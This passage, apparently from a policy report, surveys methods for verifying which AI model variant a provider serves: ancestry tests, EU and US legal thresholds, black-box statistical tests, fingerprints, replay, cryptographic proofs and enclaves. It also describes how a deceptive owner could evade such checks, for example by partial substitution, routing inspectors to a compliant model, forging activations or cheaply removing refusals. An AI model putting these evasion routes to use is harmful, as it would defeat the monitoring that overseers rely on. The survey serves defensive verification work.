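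The second version also works on models of different designs. It showed which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It would not detect distillation, though, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights and so counts as unrelated by definition.

### Testing ancestry from the answers

Zhu and colleagues' method requires the weights of both models, which a state would be reluctant to hand over. They also tried comparing the models' output probabilities, but this did not work, because Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed from it more than two unrelated models did.

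Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, learn more from answers alone by testing whether two models agree more often than models known to be unrelated. The tester sends both models the same short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", which almost every model continues with "be". The agreement rate is the share of prompts on which the first tokens of the two answers match.

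This rate has no natural cut-off, since it depends on how much the suspect model has been fine-tuned and for what purpose. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which resemble the supposed parent in purpose but are unrelated to the suspect. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

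Suppose a suspect model agrees with S on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. If the two counts are treated as independent, the gap is nearly eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the closest control had instead scored 610, the gap could easily be due to chance, even though 62% agreement might look impressive by itself.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. It found 80 to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it identified were correct. These are respectable results for a test that needs only a few answers, but a treaty partner would not want to make an accusation with a 5 to 10% chance of being wrong. The models were also far smaller than those an agreement would cover.

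Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning on large and varied data could remove the similarity, so that the test misses descendants. Unrelated models that learned from similar data might also agree often enough to cause a false alarm. The researchers assume that the owner is not trying to evade the test, and leave deliberate disguise, such as adding noise to the answers, to future work. That assumption is reasonable when a company is looking for breaches of its licence, but much less so when a state is trying to hide R.

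Even a perfect ancestry test would not solve the inspector's main problem, because Q, R and S all descend from B and would all pass. Ancestry identifies the family, roughly as "B-52" identifies a type of bomber, and a treaty could use it to decide which base model's rules apply to an unlisted model. To tell R from S, the inspector needs evidence about their safeguards, such as the traces that weakened safety training may leave.

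### Where the law draws the line

European law already has a numerical threshold for modified models, but it applies only when someone other than the original developer makes the change. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore defines "model" broadly, so that anything the original provider does to a model after the start of its large training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the owner in the hypothetical agreement were a European provider, S, Q and R would legally be one model.

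Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission's guidelines provide a fallback threshold, as described in the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the most powerful class of models, this threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

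Removing refusals takes far less computation than that. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so its threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴. Ten million tokens can hold plenty of examples of compliance with forbidden requests, and fine-tuning all the model's weights on them takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

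Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that the guidelines do not say whether successive modifications add up toward the threshold. Llemma's extra training, for example, came to 37.5% of the original, which is above the threshold of a third, but Meta did part of that training itself when it made Code Llama, the model from which Llemma was fine-tuned. The threshold applies only to outside modifiers, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms, so Meta's share would probably not count.

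None of this makes the rule bad for its purpose, which is to spare thousands of small firms the paperwork of a model developer, not to track safeguards. The part of the guidelines closest to a treaty's type rule concerns models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission will not remove a model from this class on the grounds that its provider has added protective measures. Fable and Mythos would so fall in the same class despite their different filters, much as treaties counted a bomber by what its type could carry.

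The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably a misprint for 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Unlike the European threshold, this requirement applies to the original developer's own changes, so it could cover R. But the act gives no numerical threshold or other definition for "substantially modified", and a developer could argue that a few hours of fine-tuning is not substantial, no matter how many refusals it removes.

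The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Neither a weight comparison nor Zhu and colleagues' ancestry test would catch distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

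## Can outputs alone show which variant is being served?

Treaty monitors started with what they could observe from outside, and an AI inspector could do the same. Anyone with an account can send requests to a served model and read the answers. A black-box test uses only those requests and answers, so it is the closest AI counterpart to national technical means. The inspector still needs a reference copy of the model. Anyone can download one if the weights are public, as with Meta's Llama models, but the owner of a secret model like S would have to provide one, which already requires a good deal of cooperation.

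Most of the research deals with a commercial version of the problem. Many companies run the same downloadable model and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. A company could save money by serving a version that is cheaper to run without telling its customers, who would have trouble noticing.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs of the same model rarely give the same text. The inspector therefore has to judge whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formalizes this as a statistical test.

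The tester chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia text to continue, and collects about ten answers to each from the reference copy and about ten from the service. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where the tokens match. The distance between the two collections, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the average count for pairs within the first collection, plus the average for pairs within the second, minus twice the average for pairs with one answer from each.

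Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both collections came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could produce a 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two collections 999 times and measures the distance each time. If 3 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004.

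In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, this test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. The alterations were quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. The test also detected fine-tuning, which matters more for R than quantisation or watermarking. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through them. One of the training sets was computer code, yet the change showed up in continuations of Wikipedia text. An owner who fine-tunes R to refuse fewer cyber requests may therefore also shift its answers to harmless ones, and an inspector might detect R without asking for attack code.

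In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model on one company's service. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the test accepted two levels of numerical precision as genuine. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, along with three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI passed every test, although it had disclosed that it used quantisation. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper acknowledges.)

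### Ranking one answer at a time

Few ordinary users ask the same question ten times, so a provider could learn to recognise this test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt and take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. (This is a different team from the one behind the ancestry tests.)

The tester runs each prompt 100 times on the reference copy and scores every answer by how unusual its wording is for that model, based on where each token falls in the reference copy's list of likely next tokens. The tester scores the service's answer the same way and ranks it by the share of the 100 reference answers with lower scores, breaking ties at random. If the service is running the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same source, so every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

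Suppose the tester sends five prompts to each of two services and sorts the ranks:

| | Five ranks, in order | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even spacing | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.02 |
| First service | 0.12, 0.35, 0.48, 0.71, 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Second service | 0.62, 0.78, 0.85, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.70 |

The Cramér–von Mises statistic is 1/(12n) plus the sum of the squared gaps between the n observed ranks and evenly spaced ones. With five prompts, an honest service's statistic would exceed about 0.44 only one time in twenty. The second service's statistic is above that threshold, so it fails. None of its answers is very suspicious by itself, but an honest service would usually have produced some low ranks too.

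Zhu, Ye and colleagues used 100 prompts per test and varied the share of requests that went to a substitute model. They averaged the detection rate over shares from 0 to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05, which is its false alarm rate, and a perfect one would score close to 1.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copies of three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
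| 4-bit copies of three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Same model with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

A jailbreaking prompt is an instruction that bypasses a model's safety training. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them, and it did better than the MMD test when the provider replaced the model entirely.

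These results partly suit the inspector. An 8-bit version of Q would usually pass, and S with a hidden jailbreaking prompt would usually fail. But a 4-bit Q might well fail too, and the rank test detected fine-tuning on harmless instructions as well as harmful ones. The test measures differences in wording, which may have nothing to do with safeguards.

The difference a test detects is sometimes trivial. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's copy of a Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu, Ye and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the copy 21% of the time.

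### How a provider can hide a substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers how a dishonest provider could swap models without being caught. It could serve a quantised copy, send only a random share of requests to a cheaper model, or recognise test questions and answer only those with the right model. It could also withhold information that would help testers, such as the probabilities the model gave to each token.

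Several tests could not tell a model from a copy that had only been quantised. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy were right 49 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers are about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a one-line instruction to claim to be Llama made even that unreliable. Exam-style benchmarks also helped little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a harder science test, the copy did slightly better than the original.

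When a randomly chosen fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, the MMD test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. Cai and colleagues also tried turning off random sampling and comparing answers word for word, but no commercial service exactly reproduced their local copy's answers to 100 questions, probably because of differences in chips and software.

Token probabilities gave much stronger evidence, but a provider can stop publishing them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users can reliably catch a determined provider. They favour trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can attest to which model is loaded. These need the provider's participation, so the inspector would no longer rely only on outside observation.

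### Honest services also differ

Kimi K2 shows how much honest copies of a model can vary. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights, and many other companies sell access to the model. After complaints about tool calls, in which a model asks outside software to do something such as run a search, Moonshot built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends each vendor 4,000 requests and checks whether the vendor's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service.

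In November 2025, repeat runs of Moonshot's own service for K2-0905 scored only about 84% on this measure, so the company set the pass mark at 80%. Together AI passed, but Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. The share of tool calls in the required format is also a reasonable measure, but it ranked the vendors quite differently. All of Groq's calls were correctly formatted, while 28% of Together AI's were not.

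A low score may have nothing to do with the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the genuine K2 weights on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The first attempt produced 218 usable tool calls, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service. The software had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, garbled some empty messages, and rejected calls whose labels were slightly unusual. After repairs to the prompt template, usable calls rose to about 1,000. An inspector who tested this server before the repairs would have had strong statistical evidence that the owner was serving the wrong model, even though the weights were genuine.

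In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI reports that it has since found such differences to be widespread and traced many of the complaints to wrong sampling settings. Its newer set of checks takes about 15 hours on 16 chips. One check uses long mathematical answers because short ones can hide the damage from quantisation. Developers can also be wrong about their own services. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went undetected for weeks.

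Providers choose different degrees of randomness, penalties for repetition and default instructions, usually without documenting them. A test that tolerates all this variation may no longer detect cheating. For *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 26 apparently honest endpoints serving two recent models, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemma. They recalibrated the rank and MMD tests to accept a wide range of provider settings. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test ever detected a provider that sent 10% of its traffic to another model.

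Their own test works better because an honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few that don't fit. It has three steps:

1. Measure how surprising each answer is under the reference copy, compared with a typical answer from that copy.
2. Adjust one setting, the temperature, which controls randomness, until the batch as a whole looks typical.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain.

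With 10% substitution and 200 requests, this test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request settings. It flagged each honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time, but that low rate depended on knowing which settings honest providers use. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the permitted settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time.

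In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, the test also flagged an endpoint that added hidden instructions. But 4-bit copies passed when answers were short. When answers were long, the test detected one source of the previous Qwen release at most 7% of the time, even when that source supplied a quarter of the answers. R might be even harder to detect because it is a lightly fine-tuned copy of S rather than a separate release, but Mei and colleagues did not test a substitute with weakened safety training.

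### Fingerprints and resellers

Fingerprinting identifies a model from recognisable patterns in its answers. Sometimes a developer plants the pattern, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. If a rival's product gives the same reply, the developer has evidence of copying. A thief would probably fine-tune the stolen model before using it, so a good ownership fingerprint has to survive fine-tuning.

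Like an ancestry test, an ownership fingerprint is unsuitable for checking variants, because S, Q and R would all carry a fingerprint planted in B. Zhu, Ye and colleagues note that an audit has the opposite aim, since it should detect the changes that an ownership fingerprint ignores.

Fingerprints can still expose cruder substitutions. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some endpoints scored lower than the official model for harmfulness, and others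 scored nearly twice as high.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match with another model as evidence of substitution, but not proof. They also warn that passing the test is not evidence of what an endpoint will serve later.

Testers without the weights could use the developers' own services as a reference, and *KBF* (2026) proposes a test designed for that situation. It suits a customer who trusts Google but not a reseller. Under the hypothetical agreement, though, the official service belongs to the owner, whose honesty is in question.

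### Reasoning summaries as evidence

Some services hide a model's full reasoning but show a short summary of it beside the answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use only this summary as evidence during the audit. To prepare their system, Summark, an auditor chooses a secret list of words and word pieces for each declared model, covering about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on file that makes the model use them more often in its summaries. During the audit, the auditor counts how many words in a published summary are on the list for the claimed model.

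The experiments used four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system detected a swap from a single summary in 97.5 to 100% of cases on average, depending on the subject. The final answers were about as good as without the add-on, which affects only the summaries. The system also usually detected 8-bit copies of the three larger models, but for copies of the smallest model, the detection rate fell to 3.6% on coding tasks.

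Shuffling sentences or deleting words to evade detection had little effect, but rewriting the summaries through a second language cut the average detection rate to 79%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also trained substitute models to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case the auditor accepted 63% of these forgeries.

The main difficulty for an inspector is that Summark defines a model by its family and size, so S and R would share one word list. The researchers did not test whether the mark changes when safety training does. A deceptive owner could also have R write the answer and S write the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that when separate systems produce the two, the test covers only the summary. Because the owner has to run the auditor's add-on for every summary, Summark is closer to an agreed marking on an aircraft than to observation by satellite.

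### Careless owners and deceptive owners

A careless owner treats the inspector like any other customer, so the inspector's requests are a fair sample of the traffic. A few hundred of them can often reveal the wrong model, a hidden prompt or a badly quantised copy at very little cost. The inspector can tell that something differs but usually needs the owner's help to find out why, as with the Kimi K2 server. An agreement should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to question the owner, not as proof of a violation. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag a compliant service two or three times a year. Requiring two independent failures in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 400 for any given pair of tests.

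Ordinary prompts would not reveal that a careless owner had forgotten to switch on the filters, because S answers most questions the same way with or without them. To check the filters, the inspector has to send requests that they should block, but a deceptive owner would find those requests the easiest to recognise.

Deception is a much harder problem for black-box tests than it was for satellites, because a server can give each caller a different model, while a missile silo looks the same to every satellite. If the owner routed the inspector's account to S, as Baker and colleagues feared, every answer would come from S, so a better statistical test would not help. Disguised accounts might help until the owner identified them.

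The owner might evade these tests without recognising the inspector. Mei and colleagues' test raises an alarm only when the number of wrong-looking answers out of 200 exceeds a threshold, which ranges from five to eight depending on the model and settings. A service that sent 1% of its requests to R at random would return about two answers from R in a sample that size. Zhu, Ye and colleagues have not tested their method against an owner who knows how it works and diverts the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks. Statistical tests also accept many different texts as consistent with one model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this leaves a cheat more room than a test that fixes the random choices in advance.

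A failed test can still be useful against a deceptive owner. If an inspector using a disguised account got attack code from a server labelled S, the owner would have to explain why. A passed test supports the origin claim only for the requests the inspector sent, at the time they were sent, and gives no evidence for the completeness claim.

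## Can recomputing outputs prove that the declared weights produced them?

Replay verification leaves a cheat far less room than a black-box test does. The inspector takes an output that the owner has already delivered, gives the reference copy the same input and the same random choices, and checks whether it produces the same text. For S, the method would work like this:

1. The owner commits to S's weights by giving the inspector their cryptographic hash, and does the same for Q if it serves Q.
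2. The servers log each input and output, the settings, and the seed, a number from which the software generates its random choices. The owner should not pick the seeds, because it could try one after another until S happened to give the answer it wanted.
3. The owner commits to the log by handing over a hash of it.
4. The inspector picks outputs to check.
5. The reference copy recomputes the chosen outputs, and the inspector compares the results with the log.

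The inspector must pick the sample only after the owner has committed. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested a shortcut in which a fixed formula derives the sample from the commitment. A cheating owner can then keep altering values and committing again until the sample misses the false entries. With GPT-2, a small early language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if each sample had a 99% chance of exposing the cheat, about 100 attempts would be enough, taking little more than a second. Lim and Yong therefore want the sample to depend on a random number that the owner cannot know until the commitment is on record.

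Replay takes less computation than the original work, because the reference copy can process a finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times. For a secret model like S, the reference copy would have to run somewhere both states trust.

### Why honest runs differ

Chips keep only a few digits of each number and round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a chip that keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

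Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one. Different chips and software versions add further variation. These differences usually don't change the text, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may change too. Karvonen and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one request to a Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers.

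For this reason, the inspector gives the reference copy the logged text up to each position and has it compute only the next token, instead of letting it write its own answer. A flipped choice then counts as one mismatch and does not affect the rest of the comparison.

### Scoring a token

A model gives every candidate token a score, or logit. Most serving software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, so the inspector can reproduce them. Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far the logged token falls short of the reference copy's choice:

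δ = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T × g[c])

Here v is the token the reference copy would choose, and c is the token in the log. The copy computes the logits ℓ, the seed gives the random numbers g, and T is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero.

Suppose the text so far is "The ship left the" and the temperature is 1:

| Candidate | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
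| harbour | 5.20 | 0.31 | 5.51 |
| port | 4.90 | 0.58 | 5.48 |
| dock | 3.70 | −0.25 | 3.45 |

The reference copy chooses "harbour". If the log has "port", δ is 0.03, which rounding could easily explain, but if it has "dock", δ is 2.06, which is much harder to explain. The inspector caps very large scores so a few unusual tokens don't dominate the average.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. But altered models also choose the same token most of the time, so the inspector has to average over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report results as an AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered model scores worse than an honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens. A treaty inspector would care more about a stricter version of the measure,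 which counts only thresholds with fewer than 1% false alarms. It gave 0.977, which is still good.

The results were weaker when the honest runs came from different chips. For the same Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs on two NVIDIA chips, the A100 and the newer H200, to define normal variation, then tried to detect a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. Even with 10,000 tokens, the AUC was only 0.77, and under the stricter measure the test did no better than chance. The test worked again when the inspector used the same chips and software as the provider, or gave more weight to rare large scores.

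Software mattered even more. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the genuine Qwen weights on Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average score was 0.06, slightly worse than the 4-bit copy's 0.05. They left those runs out of their main results and argued that users must decide which differences to accept. Two states could hardly leave that undecided, so their agreement would have to name the permitted software as well as the weights.

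None of the altered models in these experiments was fine-tuned, so the experiments give no detection rate for R. On ordinary requests, R's logits may be so close to S's that the inspector would need very many tokens to tell them apart. R would probably be easiest to detect at the start of its answer to a request that S would refuse, because the reference copy would begin a refusal there.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

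Comparing tokens is a crude check, because different internal numbers can produce the same token. Activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token, give more detail. Each layer has thousands per token, too many to send, so Karvonen and colleagues compress them with a method called Activation-DiFR. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same few random directions. The provider sends only the activations' position along each direction, perhaps eight numbers in place of 4,096. The inspector recomputes those numbers and measures the distance between the two sets. This kind of random compression roughly preserves distances, so activations that were far apart stay far apart.

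For the 4-bit Qwen copy, two tokens gave an AUC of 0.9997. The method also needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC, an earlier scheme that records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. Mismatched chips were a problem here too. Detecting a subtle loss of precision with an AUC of 0.999 required the provider to send 7.25 bytes per token if it used A100s and the inspector used H200s, but only 0.28 bytes if both used H200s.

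The fingerprints in Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC show that the declared model processed a text, but they don't prove how the text was sampled, or even that the model generated it. A provider can produce the text by any means, run it through the declared model afterwards, and send the genuine activations from that run.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that this still removes the main commercial motive for cheating, since a company that substitutes a cheaper model must then run the expensive one as well. It would not deter a state that wants to hide R. That state could have R write attack code, then log a perfect fingerprint with just one extra pass of the code through S. An agreement that used fingerprints would therefore also need Token-DiFR, which is a better defence against this because S with the logged seed would have chosen different words.

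### When noise no longer excuses a mismatch

All these scores exist because honest runs differ. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the differences are not random. Using unmodified versions of two common serving programs, he found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit if five things stayed fixed:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the precision actually served
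- the way the owner splits the model across chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The exception was software in which parallel parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this behavior in some routines for models with whole-number weights, and it made Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the models he tested, unpredictable.

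An inspector with these records doesn't need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of an NVIDIA chip. For one of the two main kinds of block in Qwen3 4B, a small model, the program reproduced every number from four chips: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values he checked on an A100. It also reproduced complete passes through the model on that chip.

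He tested only NVIDIA chips, and the imitation does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. On the H100, texts of 100 tokens sometimes triggered a proprietary routine that the program could not reproduce. Exact replay probably also could not save time by processing a finished text in one pass, because doing so changes the rounding.

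If the two states could close those gaps, a comparison would become a simple pass or fail. The owner could no longer blame rounding for a mismatch, and R would almost certainly fail however lightly the owner had fine-tuned it, because even small changes to the weights alter the last digits. This greatly improves on Token-DiFR, where a small change produces a weak signal. The rounding could also reveal requests that the owner left out of a batch, because their presence affects the arithmetic for the rest. This would not work with software whose results don't depend on batch size, such as DeepSeek's for its V4 model, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement might forbid such software.

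The drawback is that a clerical error would look like cheating. Cankaya found that moving between two major versions of NVIDIA's software changed some internal values by 1 to 5%. If an engineer installed an update and forgot to record it, every later check would fail, and a commission would have to find out why.

Other developers prevent the variation. *Vosti* (2026) describes a serving system with machine-checked proofs that batching and scheduling cannot change its results. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, checks the tokens, and rolls back any that do not match. *EigenAI* (2026) relies on exact repetition, so two parties who disagree about an output can each rerun the model and check whether the results are identical. With any of these systems, the inspector would not need to reconstruct the owner's batches, but the owner would have to adopt one.

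### Proofs instead of recomputation

A cryptographic proof lets the inspector check an output without rerunning the model or holding its weights. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, then produces a file proving that those weights turned a given input into a given output. To make a false proof that passes, the owner would have to break the underlying cryptography or be extraordinarily lucky.

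Until recently, such proofs were impractically slow. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. Part of that gap arises because the older estimate counted a full proof for every token. Compared per weight and per token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, the system behind the estimate. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents.

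A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Sable works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For the 32-billion-weight model, that version and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The owner would have to serve the whole-number version and declare it as a variant, and evaluators would have to test its safeguards separately. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, and recommends Sable for models with public weights.

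Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights hidden. It handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for any given token, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB per request. But by default each proof checks only one token, and FlashProve does not check random sampling.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that gives up certainty for speed. The owner commits to all the activations from a run using a tree of hashes, which lets it reveal single values later. The inspector picks a random output unit and checks its value against the committed weights and the values that feed into it. The inspector then moves to one of those inputs and repeats the check until it reaches the original request. Following a path works better than checking scattered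 units because two related models often look nearly the same in their early layers.

They tried this on Llama 2 7B and its chat version, a pair that resembles B and S. The weights differed by about 5% on average. The gap in activations grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and the test distinguished the models on every path. R may be closer to S than the two Llama models are to each other, so the same test might have a smaller gap to detect.

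| Method | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, full proof | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Solberg, full proof | Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| Lim and Yong, 5 of 163 parts | Llama 2 70B | 1,259 seconds | 4.3 MiB | 46 seconds |
| Anchuri and colleagues, random path | Llama 2 7B | about 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |

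The machines and text lengths differ, so only the large gaps in the table mean much. The random path is tens of thousands of times faster than a full proof of the same model, but its guarantee is weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call this guarantee "other-model soundness". It covers an owner who runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's activations, but not one who runs R and then forges activations to fit S's weights. Every forgery method they tried failed, including an attack on Llama 2 that they tested with 3.5 million path checks. But they leave a guarantee against arbitrary forgery of a language model's output as an open problem. If a forger confined the false values to one unit in a layer of 4,096, a single path would have about a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it, and the inspector would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of doing so.

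Lim and Yong face the same difficulty. They divide a model with 70 billion weights into 163 parts and always prove the first and last, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. If exactly one of those 161 is false, an audit has a 1.9% chance of catching it, and raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits. An owner who simply ran R would make nearly every part false and fail at once. The 1.9% figure applies to a careful forger who falsifies only one part, which is the case a treaty has to guard against.

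A proof can also allow for some noise. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the owner proves how far the logits it used are from those of a committed full-precision model. An inspector could use this to accept Q without a separate declaration. However, a tolerance wide enough for Q might also admit R, as with the distance between weights.

### Recomputing inside the owner's own chips

AFTUNE, described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the weights secret in a different way. The owner runs the model at nearly full speed on ordinary chips and records hashes of the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The inspector later chooses a block, and a secure enclave (a protected area of a processor in the owner's data centre) loads that block's weights, recomputes its output, and reports only whether the result agrees with the record. Each block's output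 is the next block's input, so the checks link together from the request to the answer.

Recording slowed two language models by 4 to 15% and used up to about 4 MB per request. Checking one block took between 6 and 27 seconds. Rounding was the weak point. In the 16-bit format they tested, Jin and colleagues found changes to the activations that altered the model's answer but were no larger than the rounding error in an honest run. With 32-bit numbers, that error was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the attacks were detectable, so they recommend 32 bits as a minimum. That doubles the memory for a model served in 16 bits. Cankaya's imitation of chip rounding runs on ordinary processors, so in principle an enclave could use it and need no error tolerance, but neither team tested the combination.

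AFTUNE and any scheme that loads the whole model into protected hardware depend on attestation. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that outsiders can link to the manufacturer. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. A match means the agreed program is running, provided that the key is still secret and the chip works as its maker describes.

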